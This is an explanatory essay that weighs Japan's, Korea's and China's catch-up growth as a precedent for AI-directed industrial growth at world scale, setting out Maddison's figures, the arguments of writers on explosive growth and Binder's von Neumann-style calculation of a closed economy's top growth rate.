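# East Asian catch-up growth as a precedent for AI-directed industrial growth at world scale

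## How Japan, Korea and China grew, and how large they were

East Asian catch-up growth is the rapid industrial growth that began in Japan around 1950, spread to South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore, and reached China after 1978. Some writers on artificial intelligence treat it as a precedent. They reason that if ordinary firms and governments could expand a national economy by 8 or 9% a year for decades, industry planned and run by AI systems might do at least as well. But Japan, Korea and China bought machines, materials and know-how from a larger world economy and sold goods back to it. A buildout covering the whole world would have no outside economy to trade with, so it is unclear how much of the East Asian record would apply.

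### The three booms

The standard long-run figures come from Angus Maddison, an economic historian who estimated national output for most of the world. His unit, the 1990 international dollar, adjusts for price differences between countries, so a haircut in Seoul counts as much as the same haircut in Chicago. In the table below, Japan's row comes from Maddison's *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD* (2003), and China's comes from his *Shares of the Rich and the Rest in the World Economy*. Korea's shares are national figures from GGDC, a research centre at the University of Groningen, divided by Maddison's world totals. Korea's growth rate is for gross national product and comes from Country Studies' *The Economy*.

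| Country | Years of fast growth | Average yearly growth of total output | Share of world output near the start | Share of world output near the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1950–1973 | 9.3% | 3.0% (1950) | 7.8% (1973) |
| South Korea | 1962–1989 | over 8% | about 0.3% (1950) | about 1.4% (1990) |
| China | 1978–2003 | 7.9% | 4.6% (1973) | 15.1% (2003) |

Japan's output grew by an average of 9.3% a year between 1950 and 1973, a rate that doubles output in a little under eight years. By 1973 it was 7.7 times its 1950 level. American output grew by 3.6% a year between 1952 and 1978, which is slow enough that doubling takes about twenty years.

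Japan began its catch-up with income per head at about a fifth of the American level. It also had a workforce nearly as well educated as Western Europe's and a large reserve of technical skill from military service (Maddison, *The World Economy*, 2001). Households saved heavily, and the trade and industry ministry steered firms and banks towards industries it expected to grow or export.

South Korea started later than Japan and was poorer. Income per head was US$87 a year in 1962, when Park Chung Hee's government launched its first five-year plan, and US$4,830 in 1989. In the early years, the economy grew as fast as Japan's had. The series in the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Real GDP in the Republic of Korea (South Korea)* (2012) implies growth of 9.5% a year from 1962 to 1970.

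China spent most of the three decades before 1978 under central planning with little foreign contact. The United States embargoed its trade from 1952 to 1973, and the Soviet Union did the same from 1960. After 1978 the government loosened its control of farming, let firms and regions make their own foreign trade decisions, devalued the currency and opened special zones to foreign investors. Rapid growth continued after 2003, when Maddison's growth accounts end. *The Neoclassical Growth of China* (Fernández-Villaverde, Ohanian and Yao, 2026) reports that by 2023 China was the world's largest economy, adjusted for price differences.

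The Chinese row is the least certain. Maddison cautions in the OECD's *The World Economy* that official Chinese statistics exaggerate growth and understate the level of output, so the often-quoted growth rate of 10% a year is probably too high. His own estimates also changed. The 2003 tables put China at 12.3% of world output in 2001, and growth alone cannot explain a rise to 15.1% two years later. The Korean data have a smaller flaw. GGDC's series rises by 32% between 1970 and 1971, which looks like a join between two sources. Raising every earlier figure by a fifth to correct for this would still leave Korea below 0.4% of world output in 1950.

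### What the outside world supplied

Five things came in from abroad during these booms: capital goods, raw materials, finance, know-how and buyers.

Capital goods are the machines, buildings and equipment used to produce other things. A country has to build its factories on site, but it can import the equipment inside them. Bradford and Branson (1987), in *Patterns of Trade and Structural Change*, describe how Asia's newly industrializing economies exported textiles and simple electronics and imported capital equipment from the industrial countries.

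Raw materials are the fuels, ores and fibres that industry uses, and oil is the clearest example. Japan has almost no oil of its own. On Maddison's figures, its use of energy from all sources rose from 0.54 to 2.98 tonnes of oil equivalent per person between 1950 and 1973, which is a sevenfold rise in total once population growth is included. Over the same years, West Asia's oil output rose from 86 million to 1,054 million tonnes.

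Finance here means foreign money that pays for investment beyond what a country's own savings cover. South Korea's domestic saving was only 3.3% of national product in 1962, according to Country Studies, which left little for building ports and steelworks. American aid helped fill the gap. By 1989 the saving rate was 35.8%, so Korea needed outside money mostly in the early years of its growth.

Japan and China used different methods to bring in know-how, meaning designs, processes and management habits already developed elsewhere. Japan's government promoted the assimilation of foreign technology while largely keeping out foreign owners, whereas China invited them in. By 1998, the stock of foreign direct investment was $261 billion in China and $48 billion in Japan, according to *The World Economy*.

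The volume of Korean exports grew by 26% a year between 1952 and 1978, from next to nothing, and Japan's by 13%. China's grew by 14% a year between 1978 and 2003. Foreign buyers matter partly because they provide the currency a country needs for imports. Korean shirts sold in America earned the dollars that paid for Japanese machines and Gulf oil. Foreign loans can also pay for imports for a time, but unlike export earnings, they have to be repaid.

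### Why small size helps

A small open economy trades freely, but its trade is too small to affect world prices. It can double its purchases of steel or machine tools without raising their prices, because its extra orders are a tiny share of total sales.

A little algebra shows where this stops being true. Suppose a country accounts for a share *s* of world purchases of some good and raises those purchases by a proportion *g*. Let *e* be the percentage by which producers expand supply when the price rises by 1%, and *d* the percentage by which all the other buyers cut back. Then, for modest changes, the price rises by roughly

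*s* × *g* ÷ (*e* + (1 − *s*) × *d*).

If *e* = 1 and *d* = 0.5, values chosen only for illustration, a country that buys 0.5% of the world's machine tools and doubles its orders raises the price by about a third of 1%. A country that buys 20% and does the same raises it by about 14%. As *s* approaches one, the second term in the bracket approaches zero, because there are almost no other buyers left to cut their purchases and nearly every extra machine has to come from new production.

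South Korea fits the description almost perfectly, since it accounted for about 2.5% of the increase in world output between 1973 and 1990. Japan fits it well in 1950 but less well by 1973, when it produced nearly 8% of world output. It had contributed a tenth of the world's growth since 1950, though it was still one of several large customers.

China accounted for 22% of the growth in world output between 1973 and 2003, and nearly 30% of the growth after 1990. At that size, its purchases affect world prices, as they did in the markets for metals and other commodities after 2000.

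These shares are only a rough guide to a country's weight as a customer. Maddison's unit values everything a country produces at common prices, including services that never cross a border, while importers have to pay at market exchange rates, at which a poor country's money buys much less. China's 4.6% in 1973 therefore greatly overstates its presence in world markets. The shares can also understate a country's weight, since a country with a modest share of world output can still be the largest buyer of a particular ore. None of the three countries was fully open. Japan, for example, protected weak industries, and some strong ones, against imports. For the comparison with AI, the smallness in the definition matters more than the openness.

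### Catching up and working at the frontier

Catch-up growth is fast growth in an economy that is well below the richest countries' productivity and can adopt methods they already use. A frontier economy already uses the most productive methods known, so beyond adding capital, it has to wait for someone to invent better ones, which is slow. American output per head, for example, grew by 2.2% a year between 1950 and 1999.

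Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues express the distinction in a small model. Output is *K*^θ × (*A* × *L*)^(1−θ), where *K* is capital, *L* is employment, *A* is the level of technology and θ, between zero and one, is the weight on capital. In the United States, *A* grows at a constant rate. In China, it starts far lower and approaches a fixed fraction of the American level, rising quickly at first and more slowly as the gap narrows. Each rise in *A* also raises the return on new machines, which keeps investment high. Only technology passes between the two countries in the model, since they do not trade goods or lend to each other.

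Given China's measured productivity, the model used by Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues reproduces the country's growth from 1978 to 2023 surprisingly well, and that of Japan, Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore reasonably well. Productivity enters the model as data, so if imported machinery or the discipline of export orders made Chinese factories more productive, the measured productivity already includes that effect. The fit therefore doesn't show that know-how was the only import that mattered. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues take no position on what drove the catch-up.

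A simpler and more telling comparison in the same paper starts each country in the year it reached Japan's 1950 income per head, about $3,100 in 2021 prices. Taiwan reached that level in 1961, Korea in 1972 and China in 1995. Nearly thirty years after their respective starting years, China, Japan and Taiwan had almost the same income per head, and Korea's was somewhat higher. China's far greater size did not visibly slow its growth. This counts against any strong claim that only small countries can grow so fast, although most of the world economy was outside China too throughout the period.

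Catch-up growth slows as a country's income approaches that of the richest economies. Japanese income per head grew by 8.1% a year up to 1973, when it was about two-thirds of the American level, then by 3.0% a year to 1990 and 0.9% a year in the 1990s. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues project that by 2034 China's total output will be growing more slowly than America's, partly because China's population is shrinking.

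Poor countries have room to grow quickly by catching up with the frontier, but most made little use of it between 1960 and 1985. Page (1994), in *The East Asian Miracle*, compared 119 countries over those years and found that starting income accounted for under 4% of the variation in their growth. Japan, Korea and six other East Asian economies grew faster than their starting incomes would predict. Economists still argue over how much of that growth came from accumulating capital and how much from better technology.

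### The world as a closed economy

The world as a whole is a closed economy, with no outside trade or finance. Every export is somebody's import and every loan is somebody's debt, so the balances cancel. The world also has no richer economy whose methods it can copy. Poor regions can still catch up by learning from rich ones, but the technological frontier advances only when someone invents something.

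World output has grown much more slowly than East Asia's. It rose by 4.9% a year between 1950 and 1973, the fastest rate for any period in the tables of *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD*, and by about 3% a year from 1973 to 2001. The 1950–1973 rate was about half of Japan's, even though Japan and Western Europe were both catching up fast. It isn't an upper limit on world growth, since most countries never invested on the Japanese scale.

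An AI-directed sector would consist of the factories, mines, power plants, robots and data centres that AI systems plan and run, whoever owns them. No country's industry works this way, so at any large scale the sector is hypothetical and has no growth record. That is much of the reason for looking at East Asia's. Much like Korea in the world economy of 1962, a young AI-directed sector could buy machines, copper and electricity from the human economy around it at market prices and sell its products there. If it grew to include most of the world's industry, it would have to make nearly all of its own machines and mine nearly all of its own copper, and *s* in the price formula would be close to one.

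## The view that catch-up growth is a low estimate for AI-directed growth

Some writers on AI think East Asia's growth rates understate what AI-directed industry could do. People ran those economies and took years to train, whereas engineers could copy a trained AI system onto as many computers as they had. Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu discuss the comparison directly in *The Great Inflection?*, a debate published in *Asterisk* magazine in June 2023. Clancy was then an economist at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, and Besiroglu was associate director of Epoch, a research group that studies trends in AI. They debated "explosive growth", meaning at least a decade of growth at least ten times as fast as the past century's, a rate they took to be about 20% a year.

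Besiroglu thought explosive growth was 65% likely once AI could do the vast majority of human tasks, while Clancy put the probability at 10 to 20%. Besiroglu argued partly from East Asia, where double-digit growth had already happened many times. He wrote that this "further helps rule out very low priors for growth accelerations", a prior being the probability someone gives a claim before looking at the detailed evidence. He asked sceptics to judge the economic arguments on their merits and didn't claim that East Asia's record settled them.

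His history is slightly wrong. He names China first among the booms of the 1960s and 1970s, but China's came later. On Maddison's estimates, neither China nor Japan averaged 10% growth a year, so the double-digit rates occurred only in particular years or shorter periods. His point largely holds, since 8 or 9% a year for decades is still far faster than any frontier economy has grown.

Clancy accepted that, given the precedent, explosive growth had some chance of happening. He added that economists don't usually attribute the East Asian booms to a sudden influx of intelligence, which is what AI is supposed to provide.

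### How other writers use the record

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use China to answer the objection that factories and equipment can't multiply fast enough for explosive growth, for which their threshold is 30% a year. They write that China sustained growth of around 10% a year and reached about 15% in single years, so the world would need only to double China's best rate, with AI helping to build and install the equipment. They think this bottleneck is unlikely to prevent explosive growth.

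Comparing 30% with China's best single year fits their definition, which requires only one year of world output 30% above its previous peak, though the comparison looks generous. 30% is three times the rate China sustained, or nearly four times on Maddison's figures.

Erdil and Besiroglu also use East Asia as evidence about saving. In one of their models, firms can buy AI workers much as they buy machines. Output is *A* × *L*^0.7 × *K*^0.3, where *L* counts human and AI workers together, *K* is capital, and the level of technology, *A*, never changes. Savings pay for more AI workers and more capital. If nothing wears out, growth exceeds 30% a year whenever the cost of an AI system that can do one person's work is below

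$150,000 × (saving rate)^(10/7).

They estimate that cost at about $15,000, based on chip prices and an estimate of how much computing the human brain does. At that cost, a saving rate of 20% is enough. If chips and machines wore out at 30% a year, the saving rate would have to be 40%, and they point out that East Asian countries have saved that much.

Saving rates are easier to apply to the whole world than growth rates, because a country's own saving doesn't come from abroad. The $15,000 cost estimate is less reliable. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that it leaves out robots and the effect of demand on the price of computing, which could be large if an AI-directed sector bought most of the world's chips. They also say that if the brain does ten times as much computing as they assumed, explosive growth looks unlikely at 2023 prices, though they expected chips to get much cheaper.

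Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, cites catch-up growth as evidence both for and against explosive growth. He first reports the objection that 30% annual growth must be out of reach because even China never sustained more than 10%. He answers that the same reasoning would have been wrong in the past. World output grew by 0.3% a year in 1400 and by 3% in 1900, and each rate was higher than any before it.

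Davidson then considers whether regulation, slow experiments or scarce materials might hold growth down. He cites the East Asian rate as a reason to doubt that they would rule out 30% growth. Large economies have grown at 10%, "admittedly via catch up growth", and 30% would be only three times as fast. He puts the chance that some bottleneck would prevent 30% growth at under half, but says he had spent very little time on the question.

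The rise in world growth between 1400 and 1900 is in one respect a better precedent than Japan or Korea, because the world had no larger economy to trade with. Davidson's 30% is also based on this rise. Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth* describes him as expecting AI to repeat the tenfold increase in growth rates that came with the Industrial Revolution. But that increase took centuries and ended at 3%, so it is little evidence of how fast people or machines can build factories.

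Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, expects much faster growth than Davidson's 30%, but he argues mainly from firms, machines and living things. In a 2024 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, he says the economy's doubling time could fall to well under a year. One of his reasons is that an AI chip costing about $30,000 does roughly as much computing as a brain, and a professional paid $100 an hour earns that much in 300 hours. He mentions how fast China builds cities as an example of what happens where governments allow construction.

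Shulman notes that some companies have expanded by 30 or 50% a year for many years. TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, and ASML, the Dutch company that makes its most advanced machines, expand more slowly than they could. Shulman says this is because they fear that demand will fall and can't train skilled staff fast enough. AI would remove the shortage of skills.

### The argument in full

Put together from these pieces, the argument has four steps:

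1. Whole economies have grown at close to 10% a year for decades.
2. They grew no faster because it takes time to train workers, absorb new methods and build institutions such as banks, ministries and large firms.
3. AI would loosen those limits, since AI systems would need no schooling, could learn new methods quickly and could manage firms.
4. AI-directed industry should therefore grow at least as fast as East Asia did.

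The first step is sound for individual countries, but the second has much less support. Training and institutions surely mattered, but South Korea in 1962 was also short of savings and dollars to buy machines. Shulman's account of two chip companies is suggestive, but it can't show what limited Korean growth sixty years earlier.

The third step is plausible for training but less so for institutions. Clancy lists building permits, professional licences and drug trials among the many small obstacles he expects to slow AI down. Shulman replies that the rewards for removing such rules would be enormous, and that a few permissive places, perhaps the United Arab Emirates, could go ahead without the rest. That is a reasonable answer on permits, but a permissive country would still need a supply of machines and materials.

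A better reason to call 10% a low estimate is the size of the gap that AI might open up. Japan in 1950 had roughly a fivefold gap in income per head to close, plus whatever America gained in the meantime. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate the corresponding gap for AI with a model in which a fraction *f* of tasks stays with humans and output rises by a factor of

*f*^((1 − ρ)/ρ).

Here ρ is a negative number that measures how badly a shortage of one kind of work holds up the rest, and lower values mean worse hold-ups. A ρ of −1 is within the range they consider plausible. At that value, if humans keep a tenth of all tasks, output eventually rises a hundredfold. That would be growth of 10% a year if spread over 48 years, 26% over 20 years, or 58% over ten.

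The formula assumes unlimited AI work on every automated task. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that this inflates the result, since they estimate that all the computing hardware in the world in 2023 could have run at most 100 million simulated workers. The hundredfold gain therefore depends on building many more chips, and the factories and power plants needed to make and run them. The East Asian comparison was supposed to help estimate how long that takes.

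### What a rate of 10% can support

Ten per cent a year doubles output in a little over seven years. The growth rates discussed for AI are of a different order.

| Yearly growth | Time to double | Output after ten years | Where the rate comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 years | 1.3 times | World economy, 1973–2001 |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 2.6 times | East Asian catch-up growth, rounded up |
| 20% | 3.8 years | 6.2 times | Threshold in the *Asterisk* debate |
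| 30% | 2.6 years | 14 times | Threshold used by Davidson and by Erdil and Besiroglu |
| 100% | 1 year | 1,024 times | Still slower than Shulman thinks possible |

Even a perfect analogy with East Asia would support only the 10% row, not a doubling every year or two. World growth of 10% would still be about twice the best rate in Maddison's tables. But calling 30% "only" three times as fast understates the difference, because growth compounds. After ten years, an economy growing at 30% is more than five times the size of one that started level with it and grew at 10%.

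The growing companies that Davidson and Shulman mention don't close this gap. A company is an even smaller customer than South Korea was. It hires people other organizations have trained and buys from suppliers that already have factories. Shulman's example of farmed chickens, which grow very large in six weeks, has the same weakness, because the farmer supplies their feed.

### Proof, floor and forecast

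How much of this matters depends on whether a writer cites the East Asian record as proof that 10% growth is possible, as a lower bound on AI-directed growth, or as a forecast of it.

The East Asian record is easiest to use as proof that such fast growth is possible. For a single country, the figures only have to be roughly right, and they are. For the world, every region must also be able to do at the same time what Japan and Korea did separately. The record is strong evidence that societies can absorb the change. Whoever made the machines, local people had to put up the buildings, install the equipment, move into new jobs and reorganize their firms, and they kept this up for decades. Anyone who thinks societies can't absorb change at 10% a year has to explain how these ones did. The record is weaker evidence of how fast the world can make the machines, since the East Asian economies could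 buy theirs abroad. Erdil and Besiroglu's argument about physical capital depends on the world both making machines and absorbing change fast enough.

Catch-up growth is a low estimate for AI-directed growth only if AI removes the limits that were holding East Asia back and the AI-directed sector keeps everything that helped East Asia grow. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country's supply of skills limits its growth to 10% a year, while foreign suppliers can deliver machines fast enough for 25%. If AI removes the shortage of skills, the country can grow at 25%. But if the whole world tries this and the world's machine-makers can expand by only 6% a year, output can't keep growing even at 10%, however capable the AI is. AI might well help machine-makers expand faster too, but East Asian growth rates are no guide to how much faster.

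AI-directed growth may depend less than catch-up growth did on having a richer country to copy. In Erdil and Besiroglu's saving model, output can grow by 30% a year even if technology doesn't improve. Normally, extra machines become less useful because there are fewer workers to run each one. If AI supplies the workers, the economy can keep adding both workers and machines using existing methods. This is the view's best answer to the objection that catch-up growth depended on being behind richer countries. It assumes that AI can replace most human labour, including physical work, and that chips and machines don't become much more expensive as demand rises.

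The East Asian record can support a forecast only if the two cases are alike in most of the ways that affect growth, including size, access to outside suppliers and the distance left to grow. Taken at face value, it would predict growth of 8 or 9% a year for a few decades, followed by a slowdown. None of these writers forecasts that. Their higher figures come from growth models, the Industrial Revolution, or estimates of how quickly machines can pay for themselves, all of which need their own evidence. Binder, and Davidson and Hadshar, calculate doubling times directly and also get figures far below seven years.

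The writers were also less certain than readers might infer from their headline rates. Davidson put the probability of explosive growth this century at more than 10%, based on a better than 30% chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time and a better than one in three chance that explosive growth follows. Erdil and Besiroglu thought explosive growth was about as likely as not if AI could do nearly all human work. Shulman was more confident in 2024, when he said the kind of transition he described would more likely than not happen, or clearly begin, within twenty years.

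In more recent work from Epoch, *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that growth surged more easily than expected in GATE, Epoch's model of AI automation and the economy, and that the model supported much larger investments in AI. They call for moderate optimism. They also say the wider debate shows no sign of converging, with the economist Daron Acemoglu expecting AI to add less than 2% to American output over ten years and others thinking world growth could exceed 30% a year.

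## The view that catch-up growth needed a larger world outside

Critics of the comparison can accept that Japan, Korea and China grew very fast and still deny that the whole world could do the same. They would argue that those countries drew machines, savings, methods and customers from a far larger economy, and that a worldwide buildout of AI-directed industry would have no larger economy to draw on. Nobody seems to have made this argument about AI in full, but its parts come from trade and development economics, and together they make a stronger objection than published critics of explosive growth have offered.

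### What the world can't get from outside

Machine-makers can probably meet a small country's extra orders from spare capacity. But if every country raises its orders by 25% in a year, machine-makers have to produce 25% more, and they need more machines themselves to do it. A Korean mill could order looms from existing Japanese factories, but countries all expanding at once would first have to build more loom factories. The same applies to mines and oil wells.

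Finance works differently, because here the limit is a matter of accounting. For any one country,

investment = domestic saving + foreign saving,

where foreign saving is the part of investment that the rest of the world pays for. It is positive for borrowers and negative for lenders, and across all countries it adds up to zero. World investment therefore equals world saving. The world can still invest heavily, but only if its own people consume less of what they produce. It has no counterpart to the American aid that Korea received.

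World exports equal world imports. A single exporter can grow much faster than its market by taking customers from producers elsewhere, as Korean shirtmakers did. If every country tries this, they compete for the same customers and push down the prices of what they sell, so their terms of trade get worse. Assuming that every country could export like Korea would be a fallacy of composition. In the early 1980s, William Cline tried to measure how serious the fallacy was.

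China's income per head rose from about 2.6% of the American level in 1978 to 30% in 2023, according to *Neoclassical China*. Firms could achieve much of that gain by adopting know-how that already worked elsewhere. The world as a whole has no outside economy to learn from, so only its poorer countries can still grow this way.

### Why trade keeps machines profitable

Growth that relies on adding machines usually slows down because of diminishing returns: with the same number of workers, each extra machine adds less output than the one before. A small trading country can escape this for a while, but the world can't. Ventura (2005), in *A Global View of Economic Growth*, shows why by comparing regions in autarky, meaning without trade, with regions that trade freely. In the simplest version of his model, a region in autarky produces

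*A* × *H*^(1−α) × *K*^α,

where *H* is its labour, adjusted for skill, *K* is its capital, *A* is its productivity and α is capital's share of income, about a third. If the region multiplies its capital by eight and nothing else changes, its output only doubles. The income from each machine falls by three quarters, which leaves little reason to buy more.

With free trade, a region's share of world income is instead

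(1 − α) × (its share of world labour) + α × (its share of world capital).

If a very small country starts with equal shares of both and again multiplies its capital by eight, its income rises to 3.3 times the old level, and each machine earns as much as before. The country moves into industries that use a lot of machinery, such as steel. It exports the steel and imports clothes and other goods that take a lot of labour, so no industry needs more machines per worker.

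If all countries multiply their capital by eight, they can't all specialize in steel and import their clothes. World income doubles and the return on machines falls by three quarters everywhere, just as they would without trade. In Ventura's words, diminishing returns are then "global and not local". He concludes that saving and schooling can explain why one country outgrows another, while diminishing returns and the size of markets matter more for the growth of the whole world. His earlier paper *Growth and Interdependence* (Ventura 1997) had shown that a model of this kind could account for the record growth of East Asia's exporters.

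The calculation overstates how easy the escape is. It assumes that trade equalizes wages and returns on capital everywhere, though Ventura notes that wages differ greatly around the world. It also requires enough machine-heavy industries for the growing country to move into. But it includes no lending between countries, so the whole advantage comes from trade in goods.

AI weakens this part of the objection more than any other. If *H* grows along with *K*, as in the saving model of Erdil and Besiroglu, multiplying both by eight raises output eightfold without lowering the return on machines, even in a closed economy. Diminishing returns would come back only through things that AI and machines couldn't multiply quickly, perhaps land or copper ore.

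Ventura's fuller model also includes an effect that favours a large closed economy. Specialized suppliers need many customers to cover fixed costs, such as building a plant or designing a part. A small country has too few customers at home and must trade to reach more, while the world as a whole already has the largest possible market.

### What critics have said about AI

In the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), the economist Samuel Hammond objects to the Chinese precedent because China grew from a much lower base. He writes that a person can survive a car that goes from 0 to 60 miles an hour in four seconds, but not one that goes from 60 to 600.

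The car is a poor guide to growth rates because, although a large economy needs more new machines than a small one to grow by 10%, it also has more factories to make them. China's low base helped instead because Chinese firms had better methods to copy and a much larger world economy to trade with. Hammond doesn't mention the second advantage.

Other parts of the Foundation for American Innovation essay come closer. Hammond points out that when talented people move to New York, the city may become more productive while the places they leave become less so. They can't all move to one giant city, so the country gains less than the city does. The same reasoning applies to exporters taking customers from one another. He also argues that if the owners of capital spent all their income on more capital, production would outrun consumption and profits would collapse. He still expects AI to speed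 up growth, perhaps dramatically, and doubts only that growth could be sustained at 30% a year.

In the debate between Clancy and Besiroglu, Clancy suggested that a shortage of some raw material could hold up an industry however much brain and muscle power it had. He also expected limits on demand. If AI makes a service very cheap and people don't want much more of it, that service shrinks as a share of the economy, and further progress in it adds little to growth. Both limits would matter more for a world economy with no outside to trade with than for Korea, which could import its ore and sell its surplus abroad. Clancy raised them as obstacles to growth from AI and didn't make this comparison.

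### The fastest growth of the world as a whole

The best direct evidence is the growth of the world economy, which has never had an outside trading partner. Ventura gives growth rates per head from Maddison's figures.

| Period | World output per head, yearly growth | Years to double at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1820–1870 | 0.53% | 131 |
| 1870–1913 | 1.30% | 54 |
| 1913–1950 | 0.91% | 77 |
| 1950–1973 | 2.93% | 24 |
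| 1973–1998 | 1.33% | 52 |

Japan's output per head grew by 8.1% a year between 1950 and 1973, nearly three times the world's rate in the same period, which was the world's best. Total world output grew by 4.9% a year, about half Japan's rate and less than a sixth of the 30% that some writers on AI discuss. Japan was too small to lift the world average much, and the rest of the world still grew by about 4.7% a year. China's later boom was also much faster than world growth in any period, even on Maddison's cautious figures. *From rapid growth to slowdown* (Cambridge Industrial Innovation Policy, 2026) puts China's average growth at 10% a year from 1980 to 2010.

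The tenfold rise in world growth that Davidson cites, from 0.3 to 3% a year, is more encouraging, but the ratio depends on the starting rate, which nobody knows well. If growth was 0.03% in some earlier century, the rise was a hundredfold, and if it was zero, the ratio is undefined. Growth rose by only about three percentage points, while going from 3 to 30% would add another 27. The long record does not rule out 30% growth, but it does not make it likely.

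### Why the world record isn't a ceiling

The world of 1950 to 1973 had only human workers, and many poor countries weren't catching up at all. Both facts are reasons to doubt that 4.9% is the most a closed economy can manage.

Erdil and Besiroglu emphasise the supply of workers most. They favour a theory in which people produce ideas as well as goods, and output can't grow much faster than the population for long. Human populations grow by a few per cent a year at most, so the theory predicts that output can grow by at most about 3% a year in the long run. That fits the world's average growth since 1900, which Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, also puts at about 3%. Earlier, more output supported more people, who had more ideas and raised output again. This loop broke when richer families began having fewer children. AI could restore it, since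 firms can add AI workers by buying chips.

That is a good reason to think an automated world could break the record, but it doesn't explain why the world grew more slowly than Japan. Maddison's figures imply that between 1950 and 1973 the world's population grew by about 1.9% a year and Japan's by about 1.1%. Japan's economy grew nearly twice as fast as the world's despite this slower population growth, though Japan could move farm workers into factories.

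The countries that weren't catching up explain more of the gap. If a third of the world economy (an invented share) grows by 9% a year and the rest by 3%, world output grows by 5%, close to the actual rate for 1950 to 1973, even though nothing is slowing the fast third. New methods can spread very slowly. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) notes that Mali's income per head was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today. Corruption, conflict and insecure property rights keep many countries from using methods that others have had for decades. If AI helped them past those obstacles, world growth could rise a good deal even if the most advanced methods did not improve.

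However, this arithmetic can't show that the whole world could have grown by 9%. The fast third may have grown so quickly because it could buy from the slow two thirds and sell to them, so the record of 1950 to 1973 fits either view.

Even writers who expect explosive growth allow for some limit that hasn't appeared yet. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that world growth has sped up roughly thirtyfold since the agricultural era, and that one new limit, population growth, appeared in that time. A simple statistical rule then gives a 40% chance that another limit will appear before growth rises tenfold, though this figure is little better than a guess because it rests on a single past limit. After looking at particular candidates, they settle on a much lower chance.

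### Contribution and replacement

Losing the outside world would matter less if it had contributed little to catch-up growth. Kehoe and Xu (2025) compare China with Mexico, which opened to trade and foreign investment a few years earlier and to a comparable degree. China grew very fast and Mexico only modestly. One difference was that China opened while it was still moving workers from farms into factories, whereas Mexico opened long after that phase. Access to the world economy clearly isn't enough for fast growth, but it could still be necessary, since the comparison includes no country without it.

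Broader statistics are also inconclusive. Ventura finds that, across the world's regions since 1870, trade growth one percentage point above average goes with income growth about 0.3 points above average. He warns that this doesn't show whether trade growth causes income growth or the reverse.

An outside supply might also have contributed a great deal and still be easy to replace. In his debate with Clancy, Besiroglu proposed that a scarce resource can hold back rapid growth only if the economy can't do without it, advanced technology can't provide a substitute, and even a huge effort can't raise the supply about tenfold. These conditions suit copper or rare earths, but for machines the speed of replacement matters as well as the amount. Erdil and Besiroglu observe that towns and other built-up areas cover only about 1.5% of the world's habitable land, which leaves room for a lot of factories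 but doesn't establish how fast anyone could build them.

A similar test applies to everything East Asia got from abroad. Losing an outside supply matters only if that supply contributed much to catch-up growth and a closed economy can't replace it from within fast enough to sustain that growth. Foreign customers, for example, gave Korean factories a market far larger than Korea, but the world already has a market of that size. And if foreign loans paid for only a small part of East Asia's investment, a closed world could lose them and still grow almost as fast.

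## The view that a closed economy's top growth rate can be calculated directly

Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving (the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy), estimates how fast a closed economy could grow, without relying on historical precedent. He uses government data on what each American industry buys and what equipment it owns to calculate how fast those industries could build copies of themselves if machines did all the work. He estimates that they could double roughly every year. His calculation excludes foreign trade, which addresses the objection that a worldwide buildout would have nobody outside it to buy machines from.

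### Growth with one good

The idea is easiest to see in an economy with a single good, which people can either consume or install as capital. Its growth rate is

reinvested share × output per unit of capital − depreciation,

where depreciation is the fraction of capital that wears out each year. Suppose yearly output is worth half the capital stock and 6% of the capital wears out. An economy that reinvests everything then grows by 44% a year and doubles in a little under two years. One that reinvests a third grows by about 11%, which is near the rate of East Asian catch-up growth, and one that reinvests a fifth grows by 4%.

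The formula treats steel, lorries and power stations as interchangeable, and new capital as productive as soon as it is paid for. Most importantly, it leaves out workers. Output stays at half the capital stock only if there are people to run every new machine. In Ventura's model of a region without trade, multiplying capital by eight with the same workforce only doubled output. Output per unit of capital would then fall from a half to an eighth. Even reinvesting all output would give growth of only 6.5% a year, and reinvesting a third wouldn't cover the wear on existing machines.

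Binder's argument therefore depends on AI to supply the workers, as Erdil and Besiroglu's saving model does. If AI supplies them, the simple formula becomes a reasonable first guess.

### Growth with many goods

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to do the same calculation for an economy with many goods. Suppose, with invented numbers, that making one machine a year takes one machine in a machine works and a tonne of steel, and that making a tonne of steel a year takes one machine in a steelworks. Two machines therefore produce one new machine a year, so the stock of machines can grow by 50% a year, or 40% if a tenth of them wear out. If poorer ore forced the steelworks to use two machines per tonne, it would take three machines to make one a year, and growth after wear would fall to 23%.

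The economy can grow at 40% a year only if half its machines are in steelworks and half are in machine works. With nine in steelworks and one in a machine works, it would make one machine a year, just enough to replace the one that wore out. The American economy now also has the wrong mix for fast growth, and Binder expects changing the mix to take several years.

With hundreds of goods, the following has to hold for each one:

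yearly output = materials used up + replacements for worn-out equipment + *g* × equipment in use.

The von Neumann growth rate is the highest rate, *g*, at which an economy can expand its output of every good together, with nothing left over for households or export.

The figures on materials come from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed them in the 1930s. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026) reports that Leontief used them in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and that he came within a couple of percentage points. This is good evidence that the method works for an economy changing at an ordinary pace, but weaker evidence that it would work for one that doubles every year.

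### Binder's calculation

Binder sets out the full calculation in the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series of posts. He used American tables for 2017 with 398 sectors. Government figures on buildings and equipment cover only about 70 broader industries, so he gave each sector the capital requirement of the industry it belongs to. He added roads, water systems and public power stations, which brought the total capital stock to about $34 trillion.

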